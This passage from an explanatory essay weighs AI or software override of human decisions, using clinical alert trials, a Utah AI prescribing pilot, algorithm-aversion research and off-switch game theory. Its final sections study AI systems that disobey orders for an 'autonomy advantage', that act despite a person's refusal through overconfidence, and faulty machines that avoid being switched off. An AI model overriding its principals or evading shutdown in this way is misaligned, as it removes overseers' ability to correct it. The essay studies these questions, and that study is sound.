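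The test may undercount the model's successes, because the researchers could identify sepsis only in patients whose doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert for a case that nobody treated would count as a false alarm. The test may also overcount successes, since an alert can prompt doctors to place the orders that define a case. Wong and colleagues note that several other sepsis models have performed better than Epic's, and their study wasn't designed to show whether the new version saves lives.

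An alert that is right one time in five may be a good reason for a nurse to check a patient again, but it would be a much worse reason to start treatment over the nurse's objection.

### A block on a dangerous pair of drugs

In a trial that began in 2006, Brian Strom and colleagues made an important drug warning harder for doctors to dismiss at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia. They published the results in 2010. They chose a drug interaction that was unusually well suited to a block. Warfarin, which prevents blood clots, can cause serious bleeding in patients who also take the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", according to Penn Medicine, which ran the trial.

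The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to a "nearly hard stop" or to the hospitals' usual practice, in which a pharmacist intervened. The nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. A response counted as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

The block worked as intended. Clinicians gave the desired response to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the other group. At the other group's rate, the 194 alerts would have produced about 26 desired responses, so the block seems to have stopped about 85 more orders.

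But after six months the university's ethics board ended the trial early because four patients had not received a drug they needed immediately. Two went without the antibiotic and two without warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports delays of up to three days. According to Penn Medicine, none of the four was harmed.

The same board had at first rejected the trial because its members thought the block would so obviously help that it would be unethical to leave some patients without it.

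The trial's measure of success could not have revealed the delays. If the block discouraged a doctor from ordering one of the drugs for a patient who urgently needed both, the trial counted that as a desired response. The researchers found the delays only because they were also monitoring for unintended effects.

The block may still have done more good than harm. It stopped roughly 20 extra orders for each delay, and some of those orders might have caused serious bleeding. Whether the benefit outweighed the harm depends on how often the combination causes a bleed and how dangerous the delays are. A threshold probability is meant to answer this kind of question. The hospitals settled on a gentler method, in which a pharmacist calls when someone orders both drugs. About 300 of their patients a year still received the combination, sometimes for good reasons, such as treating people with HIV.

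### Accurate alerts about kidney injury

Strom's software could not identify which patients needed both drugs. A later trial tested an alert that almost never flagged the wrong patient. It detected acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook because it causes no symptoms. The condition affects about 15% of hospital patients, but fewer than half of cases appear as a diagnosis in the patient's record. Software can easily detect it from a rise in creatinine, a waste product measured in routine blood tests.

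Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, randomly assigned 6,030 patients with kidney injury at six hospitals to have an alert switched on or off. When it was on, a pop-up appeared whenever someone who could write orders opened the patient's chart. It linked to suggested tests, and clinicians could silence it for 48 hours by agreeing or disagreeing with it. Only 11 of the patients had been included because of laboratory errors and did not have a kidney injury.

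The alert made no detectable difference overall to patients' outcomes. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with the alert and 20.9% of those without it had died, needed dialysis or developed a more severe kidney injury. Clinicians recorded the diagnosis for 70% of patients with the alert, against 63% without it, and ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests. By the argument from error, the alert should have helped a great deal, because people often missed the condition and the software was hardly ever wrong about it.

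Deaths differed sharply between types of hospital.

| | Died within 14 days, with alert | Died within 14 days, without alert |
|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) |
| Two non-teaching hospitals | 59 of 379 (15.6%) | 33 of 386 (8.6%) |

The difference in the teaching hospitals could easily be due to chance, but the one in the non-teaching hospitals is harder to attribute to chance (*P* = 0.003), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were. The death rate in those two non-teaching hospitals had also been 8.6% during the two years before the trial, so the rate among patients without the alert was not unusually low.

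The finding calls for caution because Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the six hospitals but divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. They describe it as a hypothesis for others to test. They also looked for a cause and did not find one. Neither extra fluids nor the number of other alerts clinicians were seeing explained the deaths. The alert might have distracted staff from something more urgent, or prompted them to act when waiting would have been better. Larger hospitals may have had other safeguards against the resulting mistakes.

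The ethics boards had waived the requirement for patients' consent because an alert that only gave information seemed to carry minimal risk. Wilson and colleagues conclude that this assumption was wrong.

Other studies are somewhat more encouraging. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were associated with less worsening of the kidney injury, but not with fewer deaths. Patients whose doctors got alerts were also more likely to have dialysis, which could mean better care or overtreatment.

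So even when an alert finds a condition that people miss, someone must still know what to do about it. Wilson and colleagues stress that kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment. The red alerts at the Kenyan clinics had a similar problem, since better notes did not clearly lead to better outcomes for patients.

### Where blocks and defaults helped

The Philadelphia trial is not typical of hard stops. A 2018 review by Emily Powers and colleagues found that hard stops improved the delivery of care in 11 of 15 studies, and patients' health in half of the studies that measured it, according to the trade publication TechTarget. Clinicians in some hospitals accepted the blocks well, probably because the blocks seldom appeared, according to one study. The reviewers still wanted hospitals to look carefully for harm and to involve users in the design.

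Alerts that doctors can dismiss also have a good record on prescribing. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, and almost all reported better prescribing. Most of those that measured patient outcomes also reported a benefit. The review found compelling evidence on kidney dosing alerts, which fits the audits in which clinicians were usually wrong to dismiss them. But in one study, surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

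*Economic impact of clinical decision support interventions based on electronic health records* describes three studies in which hospitals removed the option to order certain tests from the ordering screen. The number of tests and spending fell in all three. That is a success if the tests were useless, but we can't tell from the totals alone whether a few patients needed them.

Results are less consistent when the aim is to stop low-value care. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* found favourable results in 12 of 28 studies of alerts and in 5 of 13 studies of order sets and preference lists, which make some choices easier to select than others.

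When a hospital removes a test from a menu, it has decided that the test is rarely worth doing. It can defend that decision with evidence about the test, and the doctors' error rate is hardly relevant. Nobody has to believe that software understands a patient better than the doctor does. The same reasoning supports a hard stop on a dose that would be lethal for anyone. It becomes weaker as legitimate exceptions become more common, and such exceptions caused problems for the Philadelphia block.

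### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot that goes further than letting software block doctors. An AI system from Nolla Health evaluates patients with acne and issues new prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can prescribe only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes the state's rules for 12 months and specifies that doing so is not an endorsement of the technology.

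Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that physician review decreases in stages. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians review the AI's decisions afterwards. After that, they check a weekly sample.

As long as a physician approves each prescription, the AI cannot override anyone. The physician's review protects patients and shows how often a physician disagrees with the AI. But when the physician rejects a prescription, nobody learns how the patient would have done with it. A long run of sensible prescriptions might also lead the physician to approve the next one without much thought, for the same reason that doctors stop reading alerts. And if the AI doesn't ask about an important symptom, the physician may not know about it either.

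One hundred patients is also a small number. If a method produces no serious errors in *n* cases, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. So even with a perfect record in the first 100 patients, the method could still make a serious error in up to about 3% of cases.

For the next 400 patients, the AI's prescriptions take effect before anyone reviews them, so follow-up could show what happened to people who used them. Four hundred cases without a serious error would lower the plausible maximum for the serious error rate to about 0.75%. But a physician may find a mistake too late to prevent the harm, and one who already knows that a patient had a bad reaction may judge the prescription more harshly. Reviewing the AI's decisions also can't show whether its patients do better or worse than similar patients who see a doctor, which would require a comparison group.

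The weekly samples can reveal a common problem or a sudden change, such as a software update that makes the AI prescribe one drug far too often, but they are much less likely to reveal rare errors. Suppose one prescription in 1,000 is seriously wrong and physicians check a tenth of them. For every 10,000 prescriptions the AI issued, about ten would be seriously wrong, and physicians would see one of those on average. The other nine would be found only if a patient complained or someone else noticed.

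Utah had already used a similar plan for an AI that renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. Before the acne pilot began, the campaign group Public Citizen objected to this kind of design in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), warning that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". For acne creams, occasional review may be a reasonable trade-off for cheap and quick treatment, since most mistakes should be mild and patients can stop using the cream. For a drug such as warfarin, a mistake that the weekly sample missed could be fatal.

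## Is it irrational to distrust an algorithm?

Doctors who dismiss software's advice may have information the software lacks, or they may simply distrust software. Psychologists call the second possibility *algorithm aversion*, which means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than the same advice from a person. Giving it more weight is *algorithm appreciation*. If aversion is a common bias, overruling people who resist an algorithm could look like correcting a mistake. Experiments do find that aversion leads people to make harmful mistakes, but they also find that people readily trust algorithms, sometimes when the advice is wrong.

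### Losing confidence in a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments in which people chose between human forecasts and a statistical model's. In the first, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read eight facts about each of a series of real former applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the student's percentile rank in the class. The model used the same facts.

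The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. The first made 15 practice forecasts and saw how accurate they were. The second saw 15 of the model's forecasts and the true results, the third saw both their own and the model's, and the fourth saw neither. Everyone then made forecasts for ten more students. Before starting, they chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all ten, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

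The model was the better bet, missing by 23 percentiles on average in the practice round while people missed by 27. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better. Even they were less likely to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one experiment that difference could have been due to chance.

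In another task, people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's rankings were off by about four places and people's by about eight, but seeing the model perform still made people less willing to use it. This also happened when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts, so pride in one's own judgment can't fully explain it.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. Before seeing any results, one group in the airline experiments expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states perfectly, but it got only 6 exactly right. In the business school task, guessing the 50th percentile for every student would have missed by about 25 percentiles on average, and the model was only slightly better than that.

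The participants' own forecasts were even worse than the model's, but seeing them reduced people's confidence in themselves much less. In the first experiment, average confidence in the model was 3.0 out of 5 among people who had seen no forecasts and 2.6 among those who had seen both sets. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.7 in both groups. People who were about equally confident in the model and themselves usually bet on themselves.

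This is good evidence that the participants were wrong to distrust the algorithm. They had the same facts as the model and were paid for accuracy, and the researchers knew every outcome. Private information or different aims therefore can't easily explain their choice, though they might explain a judge's or a doctor's.

The experiment also made people choose between relying on the algorithm entirely and not using it at all. A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. That may be a good compromise when the algorithm is more accurate than they are, because people who can make only small changes can lose only a little of its accuracy, while those who reject it lose the whole advantage.

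### The same advice with a different label

People often trust advice from an algorithm more than advice from other people when they have not seen either make a mistake. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their guess. Half read that the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged earlier participants' guesses.

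The researchers measured each person's *weight on advice*:

Weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

Weight on advice measures how far a person moves toward advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely. If someone first guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is advised that he weighs 163, and changes the guess to 152, the weight on advice is 9/20, or 0.45. That was the average when the advice came from "an algorithm". The average was only 0.30 when the advice came from other people, which would have moved the same guess to 149. The man weighed 164 pounds, so trusting the algorithm more made people more accurate.

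The label had the same effect when people predicted the popularity of songs and whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to give the algorithm less weight.

People's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own judgment. Logg and colleagues used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments and found that 88% of people chose the algorithm over another participant, but only 66% chose it over themselves. These participants had not seen any forecasts. The two studies are compatible, because people in the earlier experiments also tended to choose the model or be indifferent until they saw it make mistakes.

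Experts behaved differently. Logg and colleagues gave the weight-estimation task and three forecasting questions to 70 national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals relied little on advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's.

Three questions are too few to show that experts should generally give algorithmic advice more weight. The algorithm gave one event only a 12% chance, and the event happened. On the researchers' scale, where 0 is a perfect forecast and 2 is the worst possible, its advice averaged about 0.68 over the three questions. Answering "50%" to all three would have earned a better score of 0.50. The algorithm's advice may have been good over a longer run, but experts had some reason to distrust it on these questions.

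People can also prefer an algorithm to a person and still give it too little weight. In a further experiment, the algorithm's advice drew on 314 people's guesses, so the most accurate response would have been to adopt it almost completely, giving it a weight near 1. Participants gave it 0.34. They gave a single stranger's guess 0.24, when averaging it with their own would have meant 0.50.

### What the larger reviews found

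Two reviews published in 2025 each combined more than 400 results. Both used Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual responses vary. Here a positive *d* means people preferred the AI to the human, and a negative *d* means the reverse.

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, analysed 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They propose that people prefer AI only if it seems more capable than a person and the task doesn't seem to need personal treatment. According to MIT Sloan, coders rated each kind of decision on both conditions to test this. The average effect was 0.27 when both conditions held and −0.50 otherwise. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 58% of the time in the first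 case and about 36% of the time in the second.

When people wanted personal treatment, they tended not to prefer AI even if it seemed more capable. The effect in these cases was −0.43 in a supplementary analysis for *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* that excluded extreme results. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis as examples of tasks in which people want someone to recognise their particular circumstances.

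A patient may prefer a doctor to software because the doctor might notice something missing from the software's data, or because the patient values talking to a person for its own sake. Evidence that the software is more accurate is relevant only to the first reason.

*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) analysed 440 effects from 76,142 participants and found mild aversion to AI on average (*d* = −0.21). Results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from a very strong preference for humans (−1.20) to a strong preference for AI (0.78). The researchers' published analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*, breaks down the average.

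| Type of comparison | Average *d* |
|---|---|
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 |
| AI performs equally well | −0.23 |
| AI performs better | −0.11 |
| Human is an expert | −0.27 |
| Human is not an expert | 0.01 |
| AI has extensive autonomy | −0.28 |
| AI has limited autonomy | −0.05 |

Much of this distrust looks sensible. People resisted AI most when it performed worse than the human, and when it performed better, the remaining aversion could have been due to chance. They showed no aversion when the alternative was a non-expert, and they minded AI much less when it had limited autonomy. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, an article about the review, also reports that trust rises considerably when people feel they can overrule the AI or opt out. These are mostly comparisons between different studies, so other differences between those studies could explain part of the pattern.

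Resistance has also declined, averaging −0.42 for 2015–2019 and −0.12 from 2020. In the later period, people no longer showed aversion when asked how competent the AI was, though their behaviour still showed some (−0.19). The latest studies in the analysis date from 2023, so they offer little evidence about how people respond to the much stronger systems of 2026.

The size of the effect depends partly on how researchers measure it. Aversion was twice as large when they asked the same people about both a human and an AI as when they asked separate groups about each (−0.38 against −0.19). Zehnle and colleagues also report smaller effects in more realistic studies. But the comparisons for field settings, real incentives and actual behaviour were each too uncertain to establish this on their own, and only 21 of the 440 effects came from the field.

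The two reviews differ on robots. Qin and colleagues found more appreciation for robots than for algorithms without a body, while Zehnle and colleagues found that robots got the worst response of any kind of AI, at −0.83. That estimate rests on only 13 effects.

### From resistance to error

The word "aversion" suggests an irrational dislike, but disliking an algorithm is irrational only if the algorithm is better for the case at hand. In Zehnle and colleagues' data, 275 of the 440 effects have no entry comparing the AI's performance with the human's, and the AI was recorded as better in only 35. Most of the results therefore show what people preferred, but not whether that preference was a mistake.

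How often people reject an algorithm's advice is also a poor guide to whether their distrust is irrational. The emergency doctors in Seoul rejected far more advice than the mid-Atlantic bail judges, but the doctors were nearly always right to do so, while most of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

Experiments can avoid this problem by setting tasks with known answers, but participants also need enough information to find the best choice. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, propose testing whether a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best response from what the researchers provided. That person would need to know how common each outcome is, how the information relates to the outcomes, and how the researchers will score each choice.

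One example is an experiment in which people decide whether to book a flight after an AI predicts whether it will be delayed. Suppose the AI flags 70% of delayed flights and 10% of punctual ones. If 200 of every 1,000 flights are delayed, it flags 140 delayed flights and 80 punctual ones, so a flagged flight has a 64% chance of delay. If only 50 are delayed, it flags 35 delayed flights and 95 punctual ones, and the chance is 27%. Someone who wants to avoid flights that are more likely than not to be late should follow the warning in the first case and ignore it in the second. A participant who doesn't know how common delays are can't tell which case applies, so neither following nor ignoring the warning shows a bias.

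The scoring matters as much. If the researchers penalise booking a delayed flight more heavily than rejecting a punctual one, a 27% risk of delay might be enough to justify avoiding the flight. Participants who don't know the penalties have to guess them, so two people who understand the AI equally well could reasonably make opposite choices.

Hullman and colleagues applied the test to 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI. In 39 of them, the researchers concluded that people's decisions were flawed in some way, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one version of the experiment. The other 29 may still have found real biases, but their results can't distinguish a bias from a reasonable guess about what the researchers wanted.

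Dietvorst and colleagues' central result holds up fairly well against this objection. The participants who saw both sets of forecasts knew how they would earn money and had seen 15 direct comparisons. Those who saw no forecasts had read that the model was sophisticated, drew on hundreds of past students and used the same facts they would get, but they had not seen how accurate it was. Betting on themselves would have cost them money on average, but it would be harsh to call that choice irrational.

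Rejecting good advice can harm patients even when doctors had no way of knowing it was good, so a hospital has reason to worry when they do. But if doctors reject the software's advice because nobody has told them how accurate it is on patients like theirs, the hospital can tell them. Their distrust becomes a reason to overrule them only if the hospital shows that telling them doesn't work and that the software still outperforms them in the cases where they resist it.

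### Trusting advice that is wrong

People can also trust an algorithm too much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines *over-reliance* as accepting incorrect advice from an AI and *under-reliance* as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance requires being able to distinguish correct advice from incorrect advice. Someone who accepts all the advice of an AI that is right 94% of the time will also be right 94% of the time, but will catch none of its mistakes.

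*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model and could change their answers. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so that in the early conversations it was consistently right for some participants and consistently wrong for others.

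When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, the helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, a good record gave the model no advantage. The helpful model persuaded people 38% of the time and the consistently wrong one 48%.

The questions were hard. In a preliminary test, students choosing between two options got 47% right, about what they would have scored by guessing. Someone who didn't know the answer and couldn't check it could reasonably follow a confident adviser. The model's answers were also wrong by design, so the experiment doesn't measure how often AI makes mistakes. It does suggest that people can't easily detect a bad adviser from its arguments alone. In another of the experiments, which did give feedback, people followed language models more often than human advisers (83% against 65%). Flattery was the tactic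 most closely associated with success.

People usually relied heavily on the algorithm at first, and their reliance fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants had reacted to errors in much the same way. This reaction protects people from an adviser that is usually wrong, but it costs them money when the adviser is imperfect and still better than they are. Training people never to lose trust in an algorithm would prevent that loss but leave them more exposed to bad advice.

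Language models may make over-reliance more likely because they can write just as fluently and confidently when they are wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, give the example of lawyers who submitted a court brief citing six cases that a model had invented. They also used language models to classify 1,339 reported AI incidents. They found that over-reliance accounted for a sustained share of these incidents over the past decade, but that share, like the 94% figure for car crashes, is not an error rate.

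Over-reliance can produce the same decisions as AI override, even if nobody adopts override as a policy. If doctors accept every recommendation, all of the software's errors reach patients, just as they would if the software had the final say. A hospital that treats every departure from the software's advice as a sign of bias could push its doctors towards this, and its records would still show that a person made every decision.

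### When the AI does better alone

Over-reliance also weakens the case for keeping people in charge, because someone who can't recognise bad advice is a poor safeguard. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues combined experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) summarises its main finding, that people working with AI do not, on average, outperform the better of the two alone. The results varied between tasks.

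In the example of the 1,000 questions, the person makes 100 errors and the system makes 60. If the person makes 75 errors after seeing the system's answers, the advice has helped, but giving the system the final say would have helped more. A study that compared only assisted and unassisted people would not show this. The finding is therefore a serious argument for override in tasks where the AI is already better than people, and an argument for leaving the AI out where people are better.

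*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically when each arrangement is best. In its model, a person has some information and receives a recommendation from an AI. A perfectly rational person could never do worse by seeing the recommendation, but real people may count the same evidence twice.

A patient has a 10% risk of a disease, or odds of 1 to 9. A blood test result multiplies the odds by six, to 6 to 9, which is a 40% risk. An AI that has seen only the same test also reports 40%. If the doctor takes this as independent confirmation and multiplies the odds by six again, they become 36 to 9, an 80% risk. If the threshold for treatment is 50%, the doctor now treats a patient whom they would have rightly left untreated without the AI's help, even though the AI made no mistake.

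Amin and colleagues measure the value of information by how much it could reduce the expected harm from wrong decisions if someone used it perfectly. The value of an assisted person's decisions is that amount minus the harm from using the information badly. The AI does better alone when the harm from using the information badly is greater than the value of what the person could add to the AI's information.

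Suppose the person's information could prevent 40 errors per 1,000 cases, the AI's could prevent 60, and both together, used perfectly, could prevent 75. Adding the person's information to the AI's could then prevent 15 more errors per 1,000 cases.

| Errors caused by using the advice badly | Errors prevented by the person with advice | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | Person with advice |
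| 20 | 55 | AI alone, which prevents 60 |
| 40 | 35 | AI alone, which prevents 60 |

In the last row, the person would do better without the advice, because they could prevent 40 errors by themselves.

The value of an AI's advice depends heavily on how much its information overlaps with the person's. With little overlap, the advice helps even people who combine it imperfectly with what they know. With more overlap, a weak AI can make their decisions worse, so it is better to withhold its advice until it improves. With a great deal of overlap, the best arrangement is always either the person alone or the AI alone. In all three cases, the AI eventually does best alone if it keeps improving and people get no better at using it.

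That conclusion should be taken seriously, given how quickly AI is improving. But it depends on people not learning, and some of their mistakes should be fixable. Software could show a doctor that its estimate already includes the blood test, and Jones and colleagues' participants became much better at judging advice once they had feedback. A hospital can test whether such measures reduce the harm enough by comparing doctors who receive better-designed advice with the AI alone.

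The model also uses a single measure of harm for every decision, which doesn't suit patients with different threshold probabilities.

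## When should a machine that thinks a person is wrong still defer?

In the cases so far, a court, a hospital or some other institution decides whether the software or the person prevails. An AI agent that can act by itself, such as one that runs commands on someone's computer, may have to decide on its own whether to go ahead or to ask and accept the answer. Computer scientists study this choice with simple mathematical games, in which a machine's "beliefs" are the probabilities it calculates with. In these games, human error gives the machine a reason not to defer, but the strength of that reason depends on how often the machine is wrong and how bad each mistake is.

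### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical robot that aims to do what is best for a person but isn't sure what the person wants. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act immediately without asking the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

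The person knows how much the action is worth to them. If they never make mistakes, they allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so the robot can't do worse by deferring. It does strictly better by deferring if it thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is highly confident that the action is good. A robot that is certain learns nothing from the person's decision, so deferring to someone who sometimes errs can only make things worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore recommend building machines that are uncertain about their objectives.

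The argument works only because the person's decision depends on what the action is worth. If the off switch went off at random, the robot would learn nothing from it and would do better to disable it. Some people's decisions are not much more informative than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding to preschool in an autonomous car, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

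### Adding human error

Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. Deferring to someone who never errs is worth 6, because the good actions go ahead and the bad ones don't. If the person instead gives the wrong answer at a rate *e*, whether or not the action is good, then

Value of deferring = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

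If the person is wrong 20% of the time, deferring is worth 4, twice as much as acting. Acting is better only when the person's error rate, *e*, is above 0.4, which is also the machine's own chance of being wrong. More generally, suppose a bad action does as much harm as a good one does good. If the action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and deferring is worth 10(*p* − *e*), so deferring is better when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, the machine's chance of being wrong. The machine should therefore act without asking only if the person is wrong more often than it is, which is also what the argument from error concludes.

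A refusal should also lower the machine's estimate that the action is good. In the example, the person refuses a good action in 12% of all cases (0.6 × 0.2) and a bad one in 32% (0.4 × 0.8). After a refusal, the chance that the action is good is 12/44, or 27%, so a machine that started at 60% should no longer think the person is wrong.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the calculation to any stakes and any pattern of human error. It shows that the machine's best choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, the average gain if it is, the average loss if it isn't, and how often the person decides correctly in each case. An overall error rate combines the last two, so it can hide which kind of mistake a person makes. Suppose 90% of proposed actions are good and gain 10, while the rest lose 50. Two people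 are each wrong 10% of the time, one only by refusing good actions and the other only by allowing bad ones. Deferring to the first is worth 8 on average, while deferring to the second is worth 4, the same as acting without asking, because the second person approves everything.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, more optimistically, that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their formula, a person allows an action worth *U* with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a higher β means a more error-prone person. If β is 5, the person wrongly stops an action worth 10 about 12% of the time and an action worth 1 about 45% of the time. Real people may not follow this pattern, since the New York judges made their largest mistakes on the safest and riskiest defendants, who should have been the easiest to tell apart.

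### An overconfident machine

A machine may misjudge its own chance of being wrong. Suppose a good action is worth 10, a bad one -10, and no action 0. The machine estimates a 90% chance that the action is good, but the true chance is 60%, and the person errs 20% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 8 and deferring is worth 7, so it acts. The true value of acting is 2, and deferring would have given 4. Even after the person refused, the machine would still estimate a 69% chance that the action is good, so it would treat the refusal as a mistake and go ahead.

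Overestimating human error does the same damage. If the machine is right about the 0.6 but thinks the person errs half the time, it expects only 1 from deferring, so it acts and again gets 2 instead of 4. Someone could cause this just by giving the machine an inflated count of human mistakes.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a machine that ignores its own uncertainty will never calculate that deferring to someone who makes mistakes is its best option. They also ran 1,000 simulations in which a machine learned a person's tastes from 30 imperfect choices. Machines that kept only a single best estimate never deferred, while machines that also tracked how uncertain the estimate was sometimes did. If asking carries a penalty, a machine with no uncertainty won't defer even to someone who is always right.

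Uncertainty doesn't guarantee deference either. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, considers an assistant, Rob, that is 90% sure Alice would like an expensive hotel. Its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking it at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. But if Rob mistakes "yes" for "no", or the reverse, slightly more than 1% of the time, booking without asking is better. Neth also points out that the original result assumes a machine that always values new information, but some reasonable ways of making decisions, including ones that give extra weight to the worst case, can favour avoiding it.

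A machine designed to be less certain than the evidence warrants would defer more, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that it would also be less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from.

### The gain from disobedience

In the off-switch game, the person makes only one decision. A machine that works with someone for longer can learn what they want and recognise some of their mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that receives a series of orders, infers the person's preferences from them, and does whatever best fits those preferences, even if the person ordered something else. Milli and colleagues call the average gain over simply obeying the *autonomy advantage*.

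If the machine's model of the person is correct, the best machine that can override orders never does worse on average than an obedient one, and it does better if the person sometimes gives the wrong order. In time, it follows only the orders that are right. Its advantage over an obedient machine is eventually larger with people who make more mistakes, although it takes longer to learn what they want because their orders are less reliable evidence. This is a strong theoretical argument for AI override, since the person gets more of what they want than if the machine always obeyed.

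The gain from overriding a person can disappear if the machine's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a travel assistant's model covers only price and speed, and its owner, who is afraid of flying, orders a train ticket even though the train is slower and more expensive than the flight. No preferences about price and speed can explain this order, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and books the flight. More orders like this won't necessarily correct the assistant, because it can't distinguish unusual preferences from irrationality by behaviour alone.

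Milli and colleagues tested this with simulated people whose preferences depended on ten features of each action. When the machine's model left out some of these features, the autonomy advantage could become negative, meaning the people would have been better off with a machine that always obeyed. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the machine became more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than one that always obeyed and eventually gained the full advantage.

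Milli and colleagues also propose a check in which the machine obeys its first ten orders and records how often they fit its model. If they often don't fit, the model is probably missing something, and the machine continues to obey. In the simulations, this machine did better than one without the check when the model was missing features, and just as well when it wasn't. They conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should "err on the side of obedience".

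Misjudging how often a person errs affects some machine designs but not others. The machine that is best in theory combines the person's orders with its prior assumptions about what people want. If it overestimates how often the person errs, it relies too much on those assumptions and too little on the orders. A simpler machine looks only for the preferences that best fit the orders. A wrong estimate of the error rate scales all those preferences by the same factor, so their ranking and the machine's actions stay the same. The simpler design is therefore safer when nobody has a good measure of human error.

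### A machine with the wrong goal

The machine can also be wrong about what counts as good. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example with a 10% chance that a programmer put a plus sign where there should be a minus. In half of the cases with this error, the machine takes an action that it scores as a gain of 54 but that leaves the person 50 worse off. This happens 5% of the time, for an average loss of 2.5. Since the most the person can gain in the game is 2, they lose overall whatever they do.

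Letting the person tell the machine to stop doesn't help if the machine decides whether to comply, because a faulty machine weighs the instruction against its mistaken goal and carries on. If the machine has to stop when told to, whatever it calculates, the person can get 1 when it works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine that can avoid situations in which the person could stop it will do so, and the large loss returns.

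Carey proposes a small, separate shutdown mechanism that engineers can check thoroughly and that works even if the rest of the machine has serious errors. People need this mechanism whether or not they are more accurate than the machine, because a faulty machine calculates that it should ignore them, and a well-designed one might sometimes reach the same result.

### When the machine really is better

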